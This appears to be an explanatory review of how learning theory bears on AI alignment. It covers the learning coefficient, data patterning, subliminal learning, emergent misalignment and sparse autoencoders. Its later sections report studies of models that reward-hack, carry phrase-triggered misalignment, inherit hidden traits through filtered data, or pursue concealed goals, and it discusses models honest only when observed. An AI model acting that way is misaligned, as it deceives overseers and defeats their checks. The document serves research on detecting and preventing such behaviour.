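Consider a Bayesian learner, which gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to e^(−n × loss), where the loss is an average over the examples. The probability of ending up near a particular solution depends on its loss L and on how many nearby settings are almost as good. "Almost as good" means having a loss within about 1/n of L. Watanabe showed that the volume of settings within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Setting ε = 1/n gives

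Z ≈ e^(−nL) n^(−λ)

free energy = −ln Z ≈ nL + λ ln n

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For example, if a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is u² + v², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is (u + v)², they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change this loss, so the data effectively constrain only one weight. When the data constrain all d weights of a model, λ is d/2, but in neural networks it can be much smaller.

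The learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 below that of solution A, but a λ that is higher by 10. The learner favours B only once 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, at about n = 9,100 examples. The switch is abrupt, and by 10,000 examples the odds in favour of B are already about 2,700 to one. If two solutions have the same loss, the learner favours the one with the lower λ, and with a million examples, a λ lower by 1 multiplies the odds by a million. The equal-loss case matters most for alignment, because an honest model and one that is honest only under observation might have the same training loss.

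Developers train networks by gradient descent, which is not Bayesian learning. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) acknowledge that the link between the two is a hypothesis with some support rather than a theorem. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards, and predicts that they will progress in stages from simple policies that perform badly to complex ones that perform well.

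### Measuring the learning coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model, but there is a way to estimate it. If the volume of settings grows as ε^λ, then settings drawn at random at inverse temperature nβ have an average excess loss of λ/(nβ). Researchers therefore start from the trained weights w*, take gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards w*, and compute

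estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*)

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used this estimate to follow the training of small transformers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the five stages they found in a language model. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. It next developed attention heads that attend to the previous token, and then induction heads, which complete a repeated phrase by copying what followed its first occurrence. Hoogland and colleagues could not identify the main change in the fifth stage. The estimate is useful here because it can detect a stage before anyone knows what to look for.

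The evidence is weaker in larger models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), written by researchers sympathetic to the theory, lists "several serious problems" with the estimates. The sampling method has no guarantee for neural networks, the results depend on a temperature that should not matter, and the values for large networks can be unrealistic.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that with standard settings the sampler moves each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. A stronger pull towards w* prevents this, but the estimate then reflects little besides the pull.

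They developed a more careful measurement and tested it on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They identified the attention heads and other components that the model uses to match brackets by removing components and observing the effect. They measured the geometry of the loss for all 144 components at 154 points in training. When a component became more important for matching brackets, the curvature of the loss in its weights tended to rise, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model. Curvature is also an older measure that does not require singular learning theory. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to individual components, but it did not track the growth of components that were already part of the bracket-matching circuit.

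Dmitry Vaintrob raises a more basic objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. For a fixed network, Watanabe's formula is exact given enough examples, but "enough" may mean exponentially many in the number of weights. The formula also depends on perfect degeneracies, which real networks rarely have. In the example with two weights, adding a tiny term, 0.000001(u − v)², to the loss (u + v)² raises the true λ from 1/2 to 1. Yet if the weights vary by about 1, an estimate based on 10,000 examples gives about 0.52, because the extra term has no noticeable effect until there are hundreds of thousands.

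In this case the estimate describes the learner better than the exact λ does. Vaintrob therefore values many of the measurements and objects mainly to treating them as confirmation of the theory. He prefers to call them thermodynamic quantities, such as heat capacity, which remain meaningful outside the limit that Watanabe studied. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, defended the theory against an earlier critic but conceded that it does not yet cover some of what people want explained, including generalisation from limited data.

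### Choosing data to change what a model learns

Measurement alone gives a developer nothing to change. Wang and Murfet therefore tried to work backwards from a desired change in the model to the training data that would produce it, which they call patterning. They sample settings near the trained weights and record, for each sample, some quantity φ that they want to change and the loss ℓ on each training example. The susceptibility of φ to an example is

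χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance over the samples. If φ tends to be low whenever the loss on an example is low, giving that example more weight should lower φ. With a susceptibility for every example, linear algebra gives the smallest reweighting that should produce the desired change.

Their most relevant test for alignment used strings of brackets. A small transformer had to accept correctly nested strings and reject others, but the training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets. The omitted strings reveal which rule a network learned. Networks trained on the original data classified 31% of them correctly on average, since most had learned to count.

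Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other, and generated more of them. Adding nearly nested strings was supposed to make networks less likely to learn the nesting rule. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell to 0.4%. Adding strings with nearly equal counts was supposed to raise accuracy by raising λ for the counting rule. Accuracy did rise, to 50%, but λ fell for both rules, and more for nesting, so this second intervention worked by a different mechanism from the one they had designed. The results still show an impressive degree of control, because both rules give the same answers on every example they added.

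Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters that gave higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. The RM-Bench benchmark separates comparisons by whether style favours the right or wrong answer. They aimed for a higher loss on the first kind and a lower loss on the second, calculated weights for 74,508 training comparisons, and retrained the model. A second version set separate targets for five subject areas. The table gives accuracy in per cent, including results on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

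| Training data | Style favours right answer | Equal style | Style favours wrong answer | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, simple target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, detailed target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

The bias changed in the predicted direction, but the simple target also reduced accuracy on questions that a model should answer rather than refuse, from 96% to 52% in the first column. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had reduced the weight of these pairs, partly because the better answer was longer. Restoring their normal weight reversed about two-thirds of the drop without weakening the bias correction.

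The theory supplied the direction in which to change the data weights but not the size of the change. Wang and colleagues chose the size by trying several values. The formula holds for small changes, but theirs were so large that 5% of the weights became negative. The calculation took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The weights could be reused for smaller and larger models of the same family but had much less effect on a model from another family.

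Unlike the data selection methods that came from the perceptron, patterning does not assume a teacher, but it does need a measurement of the behaviour to be changed. Here a benchmark provided that measurement. A developer who suspects that a model behaves well only when observed has no such benchmark. Resolution similarly predicts that singular learning theory will provide "knobs" but not the right settings for them. It suggests that the settings might come from other research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

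### Subliminal learning

A much shorter piece of theory led to a more definite warning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that did not follow a strict format, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. This training data never mentioned owls, but the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

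Harmful traits spread the same way. When the numbers came from a misaligned model, the student gave misaligned answers to roughly one open-ended question in ten, even though Cloud and colleagues had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. It also disappeared when a model had the numbers in its prompt instead of training on them.

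Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student both start with weights w₀, and that the teacher takes one small gradient step Δ that lowers its own loss. On an input x, the teacher's output then changes by approximately J_xΔ, where J_x is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small gradient step to imitate the teacher's outputs, measured by squared error, its weights move in the direction

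Σ_x J_xᵀJ_xΔ

The dot product of the student's update direction with the teacher's step Δ is Σ_x |J_xΔ|², which cannot be negative because it is a sum of squares. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are. Since Δ lowers the teacher's loss, the student's step generally lowers it too, even on a task unrelated to the inputs. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives differ from the teacher's, so the dot product is no longer a sum of squares and can be negative.

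They checked this on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits, and the student learned, using only images of random noise, to imitate three extra outputs of the teacher that had no role in classification. A student that started with the teacher's initial weights then classified more than half of real digits correctly, but a student with different initial weights did not.

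A developer can act on this result before training starts. If a teacher model may be misaligned, its outputs are unsafe training data for any model that shares its starting point, even after a filter has removed everything suspicious. Using a different base model greatly reduces the risk. The developer doesn't have to know the teacher's goals, only which base model it came from, and companies keep records of that.

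The theorem covers a single small step, so it cannot predict how strongly a trait will spread over a full training run. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) reports that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppress the effect. The theorem also does not help anyone discover that the teacher is misaligned.

### Emergent misalignment

The misaligned teachers in those experiments relied on an effect that no theory had predicted. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. They discovered the effect by accident, and researchers they asked beforehand to rate possible results found this one very surprising.

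In one control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same flawed code but did not become misaligned. In another experiment, a model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. It then gave misaligned answers almost only when that phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed the problem.

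*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which models learn a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. In one set of experiments, the size of the gradient peaked well before the behaviour changed, so such a peak could serve as an early warning. These measurements come from particular models, and, as with grokking, an abrupt change during one training run does not by itself establish a phase transition.

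Developers acted before they had an explanation. Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misalignment, even though the model kept cheating. This method, called inoculation prompting, resembles the security-class control, and Anthropic has used it to train its Claude models. It gives developers a setting to change, but the evidence that it works is experimental, and nobody can yet derive when it will fail.

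### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A very crude model can also lead to a tool. Individual neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied a small network that has to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover them. They found that the network can store more features than it has dimensions, as long as each feature is rarely active. They called this superposition.

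The simplest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are usually zero and otherwise positive, and a single number to store them in. The network can store h = x₁ − x₂ and read out x₁ as h when h is positive, and x₂ as −h when h is negative. This fails only when both features are active at once. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. Storing only x₁ would lose x₂ once in 100 inputs. If the features were active most of the time, they would often interfere, and storing only one of them would be better.

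If language models do the same, their features correspond to directions in the space of neuron activity, and there are more of these directions than neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to find them. It writes each activity pattern a as a sum of learned directions d_i with strengths f_i that cannot be negative, and training minimises

|a − Σ_i f_i d_i|² + c Σ_i f_i

The second term keeps most strengths at zero. It is the ℓ1 penalty used in compressed sensing, but here the directions are unknown as well as the strengths. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic used the method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could interpret.

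Sparse autoencoders give information about one trained model rather than an average over networks, but researchers dispute how useful that information is. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers on the autoencoders' features for more than 100 tasks and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods that use neuron activity directly. The same year, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind found that a simple linear classifier was better at detecting harmful requests, and they gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

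Sparse autoencoders have done better when people did not know in advance what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that helped, as was searching the training data. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that one feature, which they associated with a "toxic persona", could be used to predict and control the misalignment that follows narrow training.

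Wang and colleagues report that SteerRM, a 2026 method that suppresses formatting features in reward models, raised accuracy by up to 13.2 percentage points on comparisons where style favours the wrong answer. Patterning raised it by 14.2 points on a different model. SteerRM doesn't require retraining, but it does need a sparse autoencoder for the reward model. Both methods target a bias that people can already describe and measure.

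### The dispute over learning mechanics

In their April 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues argue that a broader theory, which they call learning mechanics, will support safety work. It would predict aggregate quantities of training, much as mechanics does for moving bodies. They write that "it is difficult to regulate a technology that we cannot clearly describe", and hope the theory will identify the right variables. They also expect it to help interpretability researchers, who often assume that features are directions, that only a few features are active at once, and that a circuit occupies a definite part of a network. Such a theory might show when these assumptions hold and why particular circuits form.

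Proponents of learning mechanics prefer an analogy in which it is the physics of neural networks, interpretability is the biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality is the psychology. The analogy is reasonable, but it also implies that the theory is far from the questions alignment researchers ask, since physics constrains what an animal can do without predicting how it will behave.

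Chan, who had already doubted that engineers needed theory to scale networks in width, similarly argued that learning mechanics could not be used to audit a network, because it does not aim to recover the algorithm that a particular network has learned. Chan considered the toy models of superposition more productive than the rest of deep learning theory, because at least one leading developer uses methods derived from them. A few days later, the work on wide networks partly changed Chan's mind, but not about safety. Chan still thought it far from established that theory would explain which features a network learns, and did not expect the scaling rules themselves to matter much for alignment.

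Other critics want a theory of data instead. They argue that a model can generalise only because its training data share structure with new tasks. They also argue that sophisticated theories of training have failed to explain frontier models, which suggests that the missing part lies in the data. Chan answered that generalisation depends just as much on the learner, and that nobody has shown why a theory of data would be more useful in practice. Simon and colleagues want both kinds of theory.

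In experiments on subliminal learning, the same lists of numbers change one model but barely affect another, so no property of the lists alone can explain the effect. In experiments on emergent misalignment, the same flawed code has different effects depending on why the user asked for it, so an explanation must also account for what the data mean. Existing theories of training do little to explain how that meaning affects what a model learns.

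### When proofs become cheap

AI systems may soon do much of the mathematical work in such theories. They have already done most of the work to verify the capacity of the perceptron with two-valued weights. Resolution plans to invest heavily in automated alignment research, and cites a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry as a sign that such research may now be possible. It argues that theory makes automation safer because proofs and experiments can each catch mistakes that the other misses.

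Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand neural networks before people do, which would make human work on theory pointless. They reply that theory is already useful, that people working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs than AI alone, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow themselves.

But proofs were not the main thing missing in the cases above. The theorem on subliminal learning takes a few lines, and it is useful because developers know which models share a starting point. Patterning has an elaborate theory, but it is limited by the need for a benchmark and for trial and error in setting the strength of the intervention. Resolution itself notes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that an experiment could reduce the doubt that remains even after a formal proof about a simplified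 model. Vaintrob calls the argument that singular learning theory is mathematically correct "true but boring" for realistic models. An AI system could produce many more results of that kind in a day without giving a developer anything to measure or change.
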